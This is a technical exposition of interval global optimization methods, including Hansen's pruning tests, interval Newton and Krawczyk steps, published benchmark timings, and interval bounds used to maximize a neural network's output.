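The quadratic method compares only function values, so like the midpoint cutoff test it needs no exception for the boundary of the initial box. For the same reason, it is slow near the minimum. Along the line x₂ = x₁/2, the three-hump camel function is close to 1.75x₁². With a cutoff of 10⁻⁴, all points on this line with |x₁| below about 0.0076 have values under the cutoff, so no test that compares f with the cutoff can remove them. To shrink the surviving region to a tenth of its width, the program must first find a point whose value is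 a hundred times closer to the minimum.

### The linear method

The quadratic method requires second derivatives. For functions with only a continuous first derivative, Hansen proposes a linear method based on the mean value theorem. It keeps the points where

f(x) + tᵀg(X) ≤ v

is possible, where g(X) is the enclosure of the gradient on the whole box X. Again the program solves for one coordinate at a time.

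Consider the camel function on the box [0, 1] × [2, 3], and suppose the cutoff value is 0.2. The function's value at the centre is about 5.437, and the gradient enclosure is [−7.2, 3] for x₁ and [3, 6] for x₂. Moving x₁ within the box can lower f by at most 7.2 × ½ = 3.6, which leaves it 5.437 − 0.2 − 3.6 ≈ 1.637 above the cutoff. Moving x₂ must account for the rest. Since f changes by at most 6 per unit of x₂, x₂ must fall by at least 1.637/6 ≈ 0.273, to about 2.23 or less. Similarly, moving x₂ within the original box can lower f by at most 6 × ½ = 3, so x₁ must rise by at least (5.237 − 3)/7.2 ≈ 0.31. The remaining box, about [0.81, 1] × [2, 2.23], has 4% of the original area.

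The monotonicity test leaves at most the face x₂ = 2 of this box, and the linear method's cut in x₁ also shortens that face.

Near a stationary point, the linear method deletes much less of the box. The gradient enclosure there contains zero in every coordinate, so the lower bound on f decreases in every direction from the centre. The program can delete only a region around the centre, and only if the value of f there is far above the cutoff. In the low-dimensional problems that Hansen tried, the linear method was less efficient than the quadratic method. He did not know how the two compare in problems with many variables.

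#### Slopes instead of derivatives

Later work extended this kind of cut to functions with kinks by using slopes in place of derivatives. The slope of f between a fixed point c and another point x is (f(x) − f(c))/(x − c), and it can exist where the derivative does not. For |x| on [−1, 2] with c = 1, the slopes fill [0, 1], while the derivatives are −1 and 1 on either side of the kink, so the interval containing them is [−1, 1]. If the cutoff value is 0.5, the linear method with the derivative interval deletes only the points between 0.5 and 1.5. The slope interval also shows that f(x) is at least 1 for every x above 1, so the method deletes everything above 0.5.

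The same example shows why slopes cannot replace derivatives in the monotonicity test. All the slopes are nonnegative, yet |x| decreases on [−1, 0]. In *A Second-Order Pruning Step for Verified Global Optimization*, Schnurr notes this limitation and describes the cut with slopes, which he credits to Ratz, as a different way to discard parts of a box. *An Optimized Interval Slope Arithmetic and its Application* uses such a cut instead of the monotonicity test for functions of one variable and reports considerably better efficiency. In *Application of interval slopes in nonsmooth one-dimensional optimization problems* (2025), Posypkin and Sidnev still work on the one-variable case.

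Schnurr's own contribution is a second-order version that bounds f with parabolas, as Hansen's quadratic method does, but also allows f to have kinks. He treats one coordinate at a time, because a step using slopes in all the variables would take a lot of computation and be ineffective. His test also deletes a point if it is provably worse than the point you get by changing only that coordinate to c. This comparison needs no cutoff value. For the camel function on [0, 1]², with c = 0.5 and Hansen's enclosure of the second derivative, the test removes the points with x₁ between 0.5 and about 0.618, even if the program has not yet evaluated f.

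### Interval Newton in one variable

The classical Newton method looks for a zero of a function by following the tangent at a point to the axis, then repeating from there. It can diverge or miss zeros. The interval version uses all the slopes the function can have on an interval instead of the slope at one point, and it never discards a zero in that interval.

An optimizer applies it to the derivative f′, whose zeros are the stationary points. If y is a stationary point in the interval X and x is the centre of X, the mean value theorem gives

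0 = f′(y) = f′(x) + f″(ξ)(y − x)

for some ξ in X. Solving for y gives y = x − f′(x)/f″(ξ). The program does not know ξ, so it divides by the enclosure of f″ on X instead. Every stationary point in X must lie in

N(X) = x − f′(x)/f″(X),

and the program can replace X by the part of X inside N(X).

The function f(x) = x³/3 − 2x has derivative x² − 2, which is zero at ±√2. On [1, 2], the centre is 1.5, f′(1.5) = 0.25, and f″(x) = 2x lies in [2, 4]. An interval Newton step therefore gives 1.5 − 0.25/[2, 4] = [1.375, 1.4375], and a second step gives about [1.41406, 1.41442]. The two steps reduce the interval's width from 1 to 0.0625 and then to about 0.00036. On [2, 3], the first step gives about [1.44, 1.79], which does not overlap [2, 3], so [2, 3] contains no stationary point.

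#### Division by an interval containing zero

On [−2, 2] the second derivative lies in [−4, 4], so the step needs extended interval arithmetic, which allows division by an interval containing zero. The centre is 0, where f′ = −2, so the step computes all values of 2/s for nonzero s in [−4, 4]. Each value is either at most −½ or at least ½. The program keeps [−2, −½] and [½, 2] and deletes the gap between them, which separates the two stationary points after one evaluation of f′ at the centre.

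Ratz illustrates this in *New Results on Gap-Treating Techniques in Extended Interval Newton Gauss-Seidel Steps* with two lines through the point (x, f′(x)), one with the smallest slope f′ can have on the interval and one with the largest. If both slopes have the same sign, the lines meet the axis at the ends of the new interval. If one slope is negative and the other positive, they meet it at the edges of the gap. In that second case, if f′(x) is zero, both lines meet the axis at x and the step removes nothing.

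In this example, the point −√2 is a local maximum, but the Newton step keeps it because the gradient is zero there. Hansen points out that interval Newton on its own would converge to every stationary point, including saddle points and unwanted local minima. The cutoff value usually eliminates these before the program spends much effort locating them.

### Several variables and preconditioning

With n variables, the program linearizes the whole gradient. Any stationary point y satisfies

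g(x) + J(y − x) = 0

for some matrix J in the enclosure J(X) of the second derivatives. The quadratic method uses the same second derivatives, so one evaluation serves both steps. Hansen also expands in one variable at a time, which lets him hold some variables at their central values and so narrows many entries of the enclosure.

This leaves a system of linear equations with interval coefficients. Finding the smallest box that contains all its solutions is NP-hard in general, as Kearfott notes in *Interval Newton Methods* (1998), so programs compute a larger box that can be found quickly. Hansen first preconditions the system by multiplying it by a matrix P, an approximate inverse of the midpoint matrix of J(X). If the intervals in J(X) are narrow, PJ(X) is close to the identity matrix, so each equation depends mainly on one unknown. Any y that satisfies the original system also satisfies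 the multiplied one, so preconditioning cannot lose a stationary point, even if P is inaccurate, though an inaccurate P may widen the resulting box.

The program then goes through the coordinates once and solves the i-th equation for the i-th one:

yᵢ = xᵢ − [(Pg(x))ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (PJ)ᵢⱼ(Yⱼ − xⱼ)] / (PJ)ᵢᵢ

Here Yⱼ is the latest interval for coordinate j, already shortened if the program has processed that coordinate. After each division, the program intersects the result with the old interval. This is an interval form of the Gauss–Seidel method for linear equations.

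On the box [−0.1, 0.2]², which contains the camel function's global minimum at the origin, the centre is (0.05, 0.05) and ∂²f/∂x₁² lies in [3.496, 4.008]. The preconditioned Hessian has diagonal entries [0.921, 1.079] and 1, and its other entries are at most 0.04 in absolute value. One sweep shrinks the box to about [−0.0083, 0.0003] × [−0.0042, 0.0005], and a second leaves a box about 10⁻⁶ wide. Bisection would have to halve each side 18 times to get from a width of 0.3 to that width.

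Such speed is typical near a regular minimum, where the matrix of second derivatives is invertible. Once the box is small enough, its width after each step is roughly proportional to the square of its width before, so the number of correct digits about doubles. On the camel function, convergence near the origin is even faster because the third derivatives are zero there. The minimum of x⁴ at 0, for example, is not regular, because the second derivative 12x² is zero there. The program therefore always has to divide by an interval containing zero, and the number of correct digits does not double with each step.

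Alefeld's *On the Convergence of Some Interval-Arithmetic Modifications of Newton's Method* (1984) gave the first sufficient conditions for the method to converge to a solution when the starting box contains one. Under the same conditions, the iteration breaks down after finitely many steps if the box contains no solution. These results concern solving equations, so they do not establish whether Hansen's whole algorithm always converges.

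### Proving that a stationary point exists

A Newton step can also prove that a box contains a stationary point. If the new box lies strictly inside the old one before the two are intersected, the old box contains exactly one stationary point, which also lies in the new box. The step on [−0.1, 0.2]² meets this condition. The point is also a minimum, because ∂²f/∂x₁² is at least 3.496 and the determinant of the Hessian is at least 2 × 3.496 − 1 > 0.

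The existence part is easiest to see for a variant by Krawczyk, which computes

K(X) = x − Pg(x) + (I − PJ(X))(X − x),

where I is the identity matrix. Consider the map that sends each point y to y − Pg(y). Expanding g around x shows that the map sends every point of X into K(X). If K(X) lies inside X, the map sends the box into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem of 1912 guarantees a point that it does not move. At this point Pg(y) = 0, and because P is invertible, g(y) = 0. According to *Existence of Solutions and Iterations for Nonlinear Equations* (1988), numerical analysts began to use Brouwer's theorem systematically with interval arithmetic after Moore applied it to Krawczyk's operator, although a note by Hansen had used the theorem nearly ten years earlier.

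Uniqueness requires a different argument. If y and z were two distinct stationary points in the box, some matrix J in the enclosure would satisfy J(y − z) = 0, which is impossible if every matrix in the enclosure is invertible. This argument requires derivatives that are valid between any two points of the box, so Kearfott restricts the uniqueness claim to enclosures of derivatives and excludes slopes from a fixed centre. Hansen's narrower enclosure also holds some variables at the centre, so it can support the deletions and the existence proof but not, in general, uniqueness. This makes no difference for the camel function, because the only second derivative that varies depends on x₁ alone, and its enclosure covers the whole range of x₁.

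Krawczyk's step avoids interval division and has convenient theoretical properties, but Kearfott says its result is usually wider. On [−0.1, 0.2]², it also proves that there is exactly one stationary point, but the box it gives, about [−0.016, 0.009] × [−0.008, 0.005], is two to three times as wide on each side as the box from the Gauss–Seidel sweep. Without division, it cannot open gaps, and it removes nothing from [0, 1]².

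A step that opens a gap cannot prove that a stationary point exists. Ratz shows that dividing by an interval that contains zero leaves either nothing or a piece touching an end of the old interval. If a piece remains, the new box is not strictly inside the old one, as the existence proof requires. In practice, a program uses gaps to separate stationary points while boxes are large and proves that the points exist once boxes are small.

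### Combining the two steps

A gap in one coordinate does not help to shrink the next. The program would have to solve for the next coordinate once for each piece, so Hansen uses the smallest interval containing both pieces instead, as if there were no gap. He therefore leaves the gaps until last:

1. Apply the quadratic method to coordinates whose second derivative has a nonnegative lower bound.
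2. Apply interval Newton to coordinates whose diagonal entry in PJ(X) excludes zero.
3. Apply the quadratic method to the remaining coordinates.
4. Apply interval Newton to the remaining coordinates.

If both methods open a gap in the same coordinate, the program intersects the sets they keep. If the result has three pieces, the program uses only one of the two gaps. Splitting at gaps in all n coordinates would produce 2ⁿ boxes, so Hansen normally splits the box at the largest gap and ignores the others.

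Hansen skips interval Newton for a coordinate if the reduction would delete points on the boundary of the initial box, because a minimum there need not be stationary. If the box has shrunk to part of a face of the initial box, Newton can still shrink it within that face. A minimum on the face must be stationary in the remaining variables unless it lies on the face's boundary.

Ratz tested a way to use more of the gaps. His program splits the box as soon as it finds a gap, stores one part and continues the sweep on the other. This produces at most n + 1 boxes, or 11 for ten variables, whereas splitting at every gap in the usual way could produce 1,024. On average over his test problems, the program took 82% of the running time needed when using only the largest gap, and 75% of the evaluations, weighted by the computation each takes. Ratz also tried rules for processing first the coordinates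 that seemed most useful to split, and the best rule brought the running time down to 73%. In both cases the list of waiting boxes became more than twice as long on average, and more than five times as long on the worst problem.

The gaps may not fully explain this. Ratz's program also bisects more often, because it halves a coordinate's interval when the division yields no information about that coordinate. He assumed throughout that the minimum was in the interior, so his measurements leave out the work of protecting boundary points.

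### The box [0, 1]², recomputed

Hansen demonstrates both steps on the camel function over [0, 1]². His printed example contains errors, so the figures below are recalculated, with his shown for comparison. This box is assumed to lie inside the initial box, away from its boundary.

At the centre (0.5, 0.5), f is about 0.43698 and the gradient is (1.00625, 0.5). Hansen's enclosure of ∂²f/∂x₁² is [−8.6, 9]. The other second derivatives are constant: ∂²f/∂x₂² is 2 and the mixed derivative is −1. The gradient enclosures, [−5.2, 5] and [−1, 2], both contain zero, so the monotonicity test fails. The linear method also removes nothing, and would still remove nothing with the exact ranges of the gradient.

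Hansen states a cutoff value of 0.2, but the constants in his inequalities fit a cutoff of 0.1. The recalculation uses 0.1.

**Quadratic method for x₂.** Its second derivative is positive, so Hansen's order puts x₂ first. With t₁ in [−0.5, 0.5], the inequality is

[−1.2412, 1.9652] + [0, 1]t₂ + t₂² ≤ 0.

It allows t₂ from −1.7212 to 1.1141, so x₂ can range from −1.2212 to 1.6141. This range contains all of [0, 1], so the interval for x₂ doesn't change. Hansen's figures for this step are correct.

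**Interval Newton for x₂.** The midpoint matrix of the second derivatives has rows (0.2, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying by its inverse turns the two equations into

- −4.1875 + [−28.333, 30.333]t₁ = 0
- −1.84375 + [−14.667, 14.667]t₁ + t₂ = 0.

The second equation puts x₂ between about −4.99 and 9.68, which again removes nothing. Hansen prints the upper end as 8.678, apparently a slip for 9.678, but this doesn't affect the result.

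**Quadratic method for x₁.** The inequality is

[0.08698, 0.83698] + [0.50625, 1.50625]t₁ + [−4.3, 4.5]t₁² ≤ 0.

To the right of the centre, the program uses the positive root of 0.08698 + 0.50625t − 4.3t², about 0.2128. To the left, it uses the negative root of 0.08698 + 1.50625t − 4.3t², about −0.0505. It can therefore delete the points with x₁ between about 0.450 and 0.713.

Hansen's roots are 0.42555 and −0.10093, each twice the correct value. Dividing by c instead of 2c in the quadratic formula would produce this error. He deletes from 0.399 to 0.926, which is more than the inequality justifies. This loses no minimum here, because f is above 0.1 wherever x₁ exceeds about 0.243. On another function, the same mistake could delete the global minimum.

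With the stated cutoff of 0.2, the quadratic method would remove only the points with x₁ between about 0.538 and 0.580.

**Interval Newton for x₁.** The first equation gives t₁ = 4.1875/[−28.333, 30.333], so t₁ is either at most −0.1478 or at least 0.1380. The program therefore deletes the points with x₁ between about 0.352 and 0.638, which agrees with Hansen's result.

The two gaps overlap, and removing both leaves the boxes [0, 0.352] × [0, 1] and [0.713, 1] × [0, 1]. The table also shows what the same steps would remove with the exact range of ∂²f/∂x₁², which is [−3.6, 4]. Interval arithmetic produces that range if the program writes the derivative as 5(x₁² − 1.26)² − 3.938.

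| Values of x₁ removed | As printed by Hansen | Recomputed | Recomputed with the exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic method | 0.399–0.926 | 0.450–0.713 | 0.446–0.902 |
| Interval Newton | 0.352–0.638 | 0.352–0.638 | 0.141–0.806 |
| Both together | 0.352–0.926 | 0.352–0.713 | 0.141–0.902 |
| Share of the box | 57% | 36% | 76% |

The corrected steps remove 36% of the box instead of 57%, but rewriting one formula more than doubles the share they remove. The wide enclosure of ∂²f/∂x₁² limits both methods here.

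On this box, preconditioning helps with the first equation but hurts with the second. Without it, the first equation is 1.00625 + [−8.6, 9]t₁ − t₂ = 0, and the gap in x₁ runs only from about 0.444 to 0.559. The second equation is 0.5 − t₁ + 2t₂ = 0, which requires x₂ to be half of x₁, so x₂ must lie in [0, 0.5] and the upper half of the box is removed. The preconditioned version of this equation removes nothing, because multiplying by P mixes in the wide interval from the first one. Ratz says only that the method "usually" works better with preconditioning. If the program solved both versions of the second equation, the corrected steps would leave 32% of the box instead of 64%.

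## How much each test saves in interval optimization solvers

On [0, 1]², the quadratic method and interval Newton removed about a third of the box, but the program first had to enclose all the second derivatives. Halving the box and trying faster tests on each half might have achieved as much with less computation. Experiments from 1993 to 2005 on standard test functions give some idea of which tests save more computation than they require, though only one of them switches a single test on and off.

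### What each test costs

The midpoint cutoff test adds almost no computation, because the program already needs a lower bound for each box to decide which one to process next. The tests that use derivatives take longer, and their running time grows with the number of variables, n. In the Wuppertal doctoral thesis *A new parallel method for verified global optimization*, Ibraev (2001) estimates that enclosing the Hessian takes c·n² times as long as evaluating the function, where c depends on the function.

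| Test | What the program must compute | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint cutoff | Bounds on f over the box | None |
| Monotonicity | Gradient enclosure | Up to n first derivatives |
| Concavity | Diagonal of the Hessian enclosure | Almost none once the Hessian is available |
| Interval Newton | Full Hessian enclosure, gradient at the centre | About c·n² function evaluations, plus inverting a matrix and solving a linear system |

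Ibraev encloses the Hessian once over the whole box and uses it for the concavity test, for a second lower bound on f from a Taylor expansion, and for interval Newton. Hansen, by contrast, had to recompute most of the diagonal for the concavity test. Ibraev's program runs the tests in order of increasing computation, so it computes second derivatives only for boxes that remain after the monotonicity test.

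With ten variables, a Newton step takes at least 100c function evaluations. If it halves every side of the box, it replaces up to 1,023 bisections, so a successful step easily saves more work than it takes. A step that leaves the box unchanged wastes all of its evaluations. Running time also depends on the software. Ibraev found that a standard automatic differentiation package was about half as fast as his own symbolic derivatives.

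### Switching one test on and off

A second Wuppertal thesis, Tapamo Kahou's *Some new Acceleration Mechanisms in Verified Global Optimization* (2005), compares runs of the same program with and without a test he devised. Both versions used the cutoff, monotonicity and concavity tests and interval Newton.

His test resembles Hansen's linear method. It bounds f on the slice of the box where one coordinate has its central value, uses the derivative in that coordinate to find how far from the slice f could first fall to the cutoff value, and deletes everything nearer. On [0, 1]², for example, the three-hump camel function is at least 0.374 on the slice x₁ = 0.5, which is 0.274 above a cutoff of 0.1. Its derivative in x₁ lies in [−5.2, 5], so the test deletes the points with x₁ between about 0.445 and 0.553. Hansen's linear method removes nothing from this box, because it also uses a derivative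 bound for the effect of x₂. The new test depends on a good bound on the slice. If the program evaluates x₂² − x₂/2 term by term, the lower bound on the slice falls to −0.063 and the test also removes nothing.

The gradient enclosure is already available from the monotonicity test, so the only added cost is one evaluation of f on the slice. These are four of the 18 functions Tapamo Kahou tried, with the count before the arrow for the program without the test:

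| Function | Iterations | Function evaluations | Gradient evaluations | Hessian evaluations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hump camel | 600 → 515 | 1,508 → 1,563 | 1,093 → 932 | 355 → 269 | 0.32 → 0.29 |
| Levy 3 | 32,596 → 17,273 | 99,100 → 71,032 | 54,678 → 37,607 | 17,769 → 13,539 | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Kowalik | 222,678 → 220,758 | 868,440 → 918,781 | 589,588 → 584,696 | 235,988 → 233,850 | 389 → 385 |
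| Siirola | 2,604,624 → 1,250,107 | 7,149,394 → 4,726,341 | 6,107,712 → 2,677,634 | 2,384,268 → 1,022,173 | 99,272 → 52,274 |

On the Siirola function, the test cut the running time from about 28 hours to 15. On the Kowalik function, it rarely removed anything, but it didn't slow the solver, because the extra function evaluations took little time compared with the few Hessian computations it avoided. Only two of the 18 functions took longer with the test.

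Tapamo Kahou reports an average time saving of 25.8%, but his percentages for the individual functions average only about 23%. For runs where he gave the program the true minimum in advance, he reports an average saving of 39.2%, but the individual percentages average about 32%. Some of his counts also look misprinted. For one function, the number of Hessian evaluations rises almost ninefold while the number of iterations falls by 43%.

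The test is much more useful with a good cutoff value. On one Levy function, it cut running time by 12% when the program had to find the minimum itself and by 86% when the program was given the minimum at the start.

Neither thesis switches off the monotonicity test, the concavity test or interval Newton alone. The evidence on Hansen's own tests is less direct.

### The cutoff test and the order of boxes

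If the program always takes the box with the smallest lower bound, the cutoff test saves memory but hardly any computation. The lower bound of a box that contains the global minimum can't exceed that minimum, so the program processes such boxes before any box whose lower bound is above the minimum. The cutoff test deletes only boxes of the second kind, which would otherwise wait on the list. Ibraev's more precise version is that the program never splits a box whose lower bound exceeds the minimum by more than the tolerance. *Subdivision Direction Selection in Interval Methods for Global Optimization* (Csendes and Ratz, 1997) also says that the cutoff test may shorten the list but does not affect convergence, citing *The Impact of Accelerating Tools on the Interval Subdivision Algorithm for Global Optimization* (Csendes and Pintér, 1993).

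A good initial cutoff value therefore doesn't help such a program much. *Use of a Real-Valued Local Minimum in Parallel Interval Global Optimization* (Caprani, Godthaab and Madsen, 1993) reports that first finding a low value with an ordinary local optimizer saves no computation time.

The cutoff value matters more when the program doesn't take the box with the smallest lower bound first. Tapamo Kahou compared that order with taking the newest box first, which usually keeps the list short. On the Levy function L12, taking the smallest lower bound first needed 83 iterations and 0.69 seconds. Taking the newest box first needed 28,192 iterations and 205 seconds, most of it spent splitting boxes that a better cutoff value would have deleted. On most of his other functions, the two orders needed similar numbers of iterations. Hansen's 1980 algorithm, which takes the oldest box first, can waste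 work in the same way.

Maintaining the list of boxes also takes time. When Tapamo Kahou replaced a simple linked list with a heap, a data structure that finds the smallest element quickly, the time for the Kowalik function fell from 943 to 522 seconds, while the number of function evaluations changed by less than 0.2%. With the heap, his program no longer searches the list for boxes above the cutoff. Instead, it discards them when their turn comes. Running times therefore depend partly on how the list is implemented, so evaluation counts are a better guide to what a test saves.

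### Solving without second derivatives

Ratz and Csendes (1995), in *On the Selection of Subdivision Directions in Interval Branch-and-Bound Methods*, use only the cutoff and monotonicity tests, omitting the concavity test and interval Newton. They explain that the concavity test and Newton-like steps require an enclosure of the Hessian, whereas the cutoff and monotonicity tests need no additional information about the problem, so it "would not make sense to skip these tests". They wanted to compare rules for choosing which side of a box to cut, and left the effect of the omitted steps to another study.

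Their program solved all 39 test functions, including Hansen's three-hump camel function multiplied by six. For that function, it searched [−3, 3]², always halving the widest side, and evaluated the function on 731 boxes and the gradient on 707. The global minimum is at the centre of the initial box, so the program had the best possible cutoff value from the start, and the cutoff test could delete a box only when the program first evaluated it. That test therefore removed only the 24 boxes whose gradient the program never computed. The program bisected 365 boxes and never had more than 58 on its list, so the monotonicity test must have deleted at least 280.

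This suggests that the monotonicity test deletes far more boxes than Csendes and Ratz believed. Their 1997 program computes the partial derivatives one at a time and stops at the first one with a definite sign. It computed 80% to 99% of all possible derivatives on every problem but one, so they concluded that the test could not be deleting a large share of boxes. But deleting a box on its last derivative saves no derivative evaluations. If a problem has two variables and the test deletes half of all boxes, half of those on the first derivative, the program still computes 87.5% of the derivatives.

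These deletion counts don't measure how long the search would take without the monotonicity test, since the cutoff test would remove many of the same boxes after more bisections. Csendes and Ratz give an example in which the search would never finish without the monotonicity test. One of their rules cuts the side with the largest product of its length and the width of the derivative's enclosure. For f = x₁ + x₂², the derivative in x₁ is exactly 1, so its enclosure has zero width and the rule never cuts x₁. The bounds on f then stop improving. The monotonicity test would have deleted such a box immediately.

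The gradient can also save time by helping to choose which side of a box to cut. The best rule Ratz and Csendes tried multiplies the length of each side by the largest absolute value in the enclosure of the derivative with respect to that variable, then cuts the side with the largest product. Compared with cutting the widest side, this rule reduced the time per problem by 22% on average. On the three-variable function Box 3D, it reduced function evaluations from 29,989 to 1,999.

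The shape of the boxes can matter even more. Caprani and colleagues' ordinary program took 4,874 iterations on a function of ten variables. When they cut out a box around the known minimum and divided the rest into 20 boxes, the search took 6,484 iterations. The monotonicity test deleted ten of the 20 at once, but one of the others was almost as large as the original box and took 3,267 iterations. They then cut each of the ten remaining boxes into ten thin slices. The monotonicity test deleted every slice immediately, and the whole search took 110 iterations. A derivative can have a definite sign on a box that is thin in the right direction, even if the box is wide in all the others. They chose these slices after studying where the search had got stuck, so the result doesn't show how much a general slicing rule would save.

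### When second derivatives repay their cost

Hansen's own run on the camel function shows how much the omitted steps can save. Starting from a box the same size as [−3, 3]², but with a much worse first cutoff value, he needed 16 steps where Ratz and Csendes needed 365 bisections. Even if each of his steps took as much work as 20 function evaluations, the total would be equivalent to 320, compared with their 731 function and 707 gradient evaluations. Hansen also computed the minimum far more precisely. But the results come from two different programs, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the quadratic method, the concavity test and interval Newton.

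Comparisons between programs can mislead when their stopping rules differ. On Levy 3, Ratz and Csendes needed 2,805 function evaluations without second derivatives, while Tapamo Kahou's program needed 99,100 with them. Ratz and Csendes's program stops once the bounds on f over the most promising box are within 0.01 of each other. Tapamo Kahou's program continues until no boxes are left to process, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

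The best evidence from within a single program comes from Ibraev, who varied how soon the program retries a second-order step after it fails. These steps often fail on large boxes because the enclosures of the second derivatives are too wide, so programs usually apply them only below a fixed box width. Ibraev thought a fixed width unsuitable because a function can behave differently in different regions. When a step leaves a box completely unchanged, his program doesn't try again until it has split that box a given number of times.

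He tested this on 27 functions, using Krawczyk's variant of the Newton step in one series and interval Newton in another. Waiting one or two rounds reduced the average time by 4% to 6%. Waiting three rounds increased it by 17% or 18%, but almost all of this came from the Goldstein–Price function, where the time rose to about six times its original value in both series. Without that function, waiting three rounds would have left the average about unchanged with Krawczyk's step and reduced it by about 3% with interval Newton.

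On the six-variable Hartman function, by contrast, waiting three rounds saved more than a quarter of the time, so many of the postponed steps must have been wasted. The Hessian-free results may explain the difference. Ratz and Csendes needed 87,217 function evaluations for Goldstein–Price, the most for any function in their set, and 1,631 for the Hartman function. The formula for Goldstein–Price multiplies two long polynomials in which each variable occurs many times, so its enclosures are probably too wide for the tests that need less computation until the boxes are very small. Second derivatives would then be worth computing early. Ibraev does not explain why the time for Goldstein–Price rises by less than 20% at the second round and then jumps at the third.

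This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of interval Newton either. In Ibraev's final algorithm, a waiting box also skips the concavity test and the Taylor bound, because the program doesn't compute its Hessian.

A Newton step may shrink some sides of a box and leave others unchanged. At first, Ibraev split a box only if Krawczyk's step had changed none of its sides. When he also split boxes with at least one unchanged side, the average time fell by 25%, and the time on L12 fell from 67.5 to 11.8 seconds. Splitting after every step saved less, 17% on average.

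### The limits of the test sets

Of the 39 functions that Ratz and Csendes used, 31 have at most five variables. The largest has 30, but it varies by less than their tolerance over the initial box, so the program finished after three function evaluations. The 1997 study includes a function of 50 variables that took about 1,100 evaluations. This shows that a large problem can be easy, but it is little evidence of how the tests perform on large problems that are hard. Since the computation needed for a Hessian grows with n², these results can't show whether second derivatives would still be worthwhile with hundreds of variables.

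The functions are also mostly short, smooth formulas with useful second derivatives. Ibraev assumes that the minimum is stationary, as do Ratz and Csendes, so their monotonicity tests discard a box without checking whether it touches the boundary. If the minimum were on the boundary, the test would have to keep some faces and would save less.

The machines ranged from a T800 transputer, a 1980s processor, to a 2.8 GHz Pentium IV. The relative speeds of arithmetic and memory access have changed since then. The shortest runs were also too short to time accurately. One of Tapamo Kahou's two slowdowns, for example, was from 0.05 to 0.06 seconds.

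## Minimising a neural network's output with interval optimization

A trained network is a formula that a program can evaluate on boxes. If its activation functions are smooth, the network is twice differentiable, so all of Hansen's tests apply to it in principle. The main difficulty is that every input enters every neuron of the first layer, so each variable occurs many times and the enclosures are wide.

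### Finding the best action

In *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (2009), De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder look for the inputs that maximize the output of a network with fixed weights. Their problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to control a system by trial and error. In one variant, Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state. To choose an action, the program fixes the inputs that describe the state and searches for the action with the highest output. It repeats this search at every time step. De Weerdt and colleagues also want to find every maximizer, which gives the program all the optimal actions.

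Maximizing f is the same as minimizing −f, so Hansen's tests carry over with the directions reversed. The cutoff value is now the largest output found so far, and the program discards a box if the upper bound on it is below the cutoff. De Weerdt and colleagues add three steps to this basic search, which Li, Li and Du had already used in 2007 to train networks:

- **Midpoint evaluation.** This works as in Hansen's algorithm.
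- **Monotonicity test.** The program encloses the network's partial derivatives by evaluating their formulas in interval arithmetic. Like Hansen's, it may keep all or part of a box on the border of the search region, since the best action may be the largest one allowed.
- **Contraction.** The program uses a derivative enclosure and the cutoff value to remove part of a box, one coordinate at a time.

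The contraction, which De Weerdt and colleagues call a Newton step, keeps points where the output could reach the cutoff, whereas interval Newton keeps points where the gradient could be zero. The contraction is therefore closer to Hansen's linear method. De Weerdt and colleagues' program has no concavity test and no interval Newton step on the gradient, so the basic version needs no second derivatives.

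### The tests on a network with two neurons

A small network shows how these steps work together:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1)

Its graph is a single hump, with a maximum of about 1.523 at x = 0. Suppose the search region is [−2, 4]. The output at the centre, x = 1, is about 0.964, and the program uses this as the first cutoff value. It then splits the region in half, into [−2, 1] and [1, 4].

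On [1, 4], the first term is at most tanh 5 ≈ 0.9999 and the second subtracts at least 0, so the upper bound on f is about 0.9999. This is just above the cutoff, so the box stays. The derivative, tanh²(x − 1) − tanh²(x + 1), has an enclosure of about [−1.00, 0.06]. This contains zero, so the monotonicity test also fails, although f decreases throughout the box.

The program next evaluates the centre of the other half, x = −0.5, where the output is about 1.367. This value becomes the new cutoff and eliminates [1, 4]. Without it, the program would have had to halve [1, 4]. The first cutoff would then have removed [2.5, 4], and the monotonicity test would have removed [1, 2.5], where the derivative lies in about [−1.00, −0.11].

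### Taylor models and pairs of polynomials

De Weerdt and colleagues found ordinary interval bounds unsatisfactory because the repeated variables make the bounds too wide and because the bounds don't show where in the box the output is high or low. Taylor models address both problems. A Taylor model is a polynomial that approximates the function around one point of the box, plus an interval, called the remainder, that contains the approximation error everywhere on the box.

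On [−0.1, 0.1], interval arithmetic bounds the output of the two-neuron network by [1.433, 1.601], while the true range is about [1.517, 1.523]. At x = 0 the slopes of the two terms cancel, so a first-order Taylor model is the constant 1.523 plus a small remainder. The Taylor model gives about [1.515, 1.523], a twentieth as wide as the interval bound.

On large boxes, however, the remainder can become very large. For a single neuron tanh(x) on [−3, 3], expanded around 0, the second derivative is −2 tanh x · (1 − tanh² x). Bounding each factor separately gives a remainder of about ±9, although tanh never leaves [−1, 1]. A higher-order expansion can have an even larger remainder in networks of radial basis functions, whose neurons respond to the distance between the input and a fixed centre, because each further derivative contains more occurrences of the input. De Weerdt and colleagues therefore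 intersect the Taylor bounds with ordinary interval bounds, which are mostly tighter until the boxes are small.

A second-order Taylor model can also be used to contract the box, much like Hansen's quadratic method. The model uses exact second derivatives at one point but needs bounds on the third derivatives over the box.

They propose instead to bound each neuron between two polynomials that stay within the interval bounds. For a tanh neuron, both are straight lines. The upper line meets the curve at the right end of the neuron's input range, the lower line meets it at the left end, and each is as steep as it can be without crossing the curve. Multiplying each neuron's lines by its output weight and adding them up gives linear bounds on the whole network.

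In the two-neuron example, these lines show that on [1, 4] the output is at most about 0.999 − 0.33(x − 1). With the first cutoff of 0.964, the program can delete every point above x ≈ 1.11, whereas with the interval bound it could delete nothing. Many verifiers now use such linear bounds, including the line above relu used to prove Bunel and colleagues' example without splitting.

### What the timings show

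De Weerdt and colleagues timed six versions of their program, which used interval arithmetic, Taylor models or polynomial pairs, each with and without contraction. They ran each version on batches of 250 random networks with one hidden layer and one, two or three inputs, and stopped splitting boxes when they were 1% as wide as the input range. They report relative running times but no box counts.

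Polynomial pairs with contraction were fastest on all the radial basis networks and on tanh networks with two or three inputs. On tanh networks with one input and few neurons, plain interval arithmetic without contraction was fastest, because the better bounds took too long to compute. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of neurons but rose considerably with the number of inputs.

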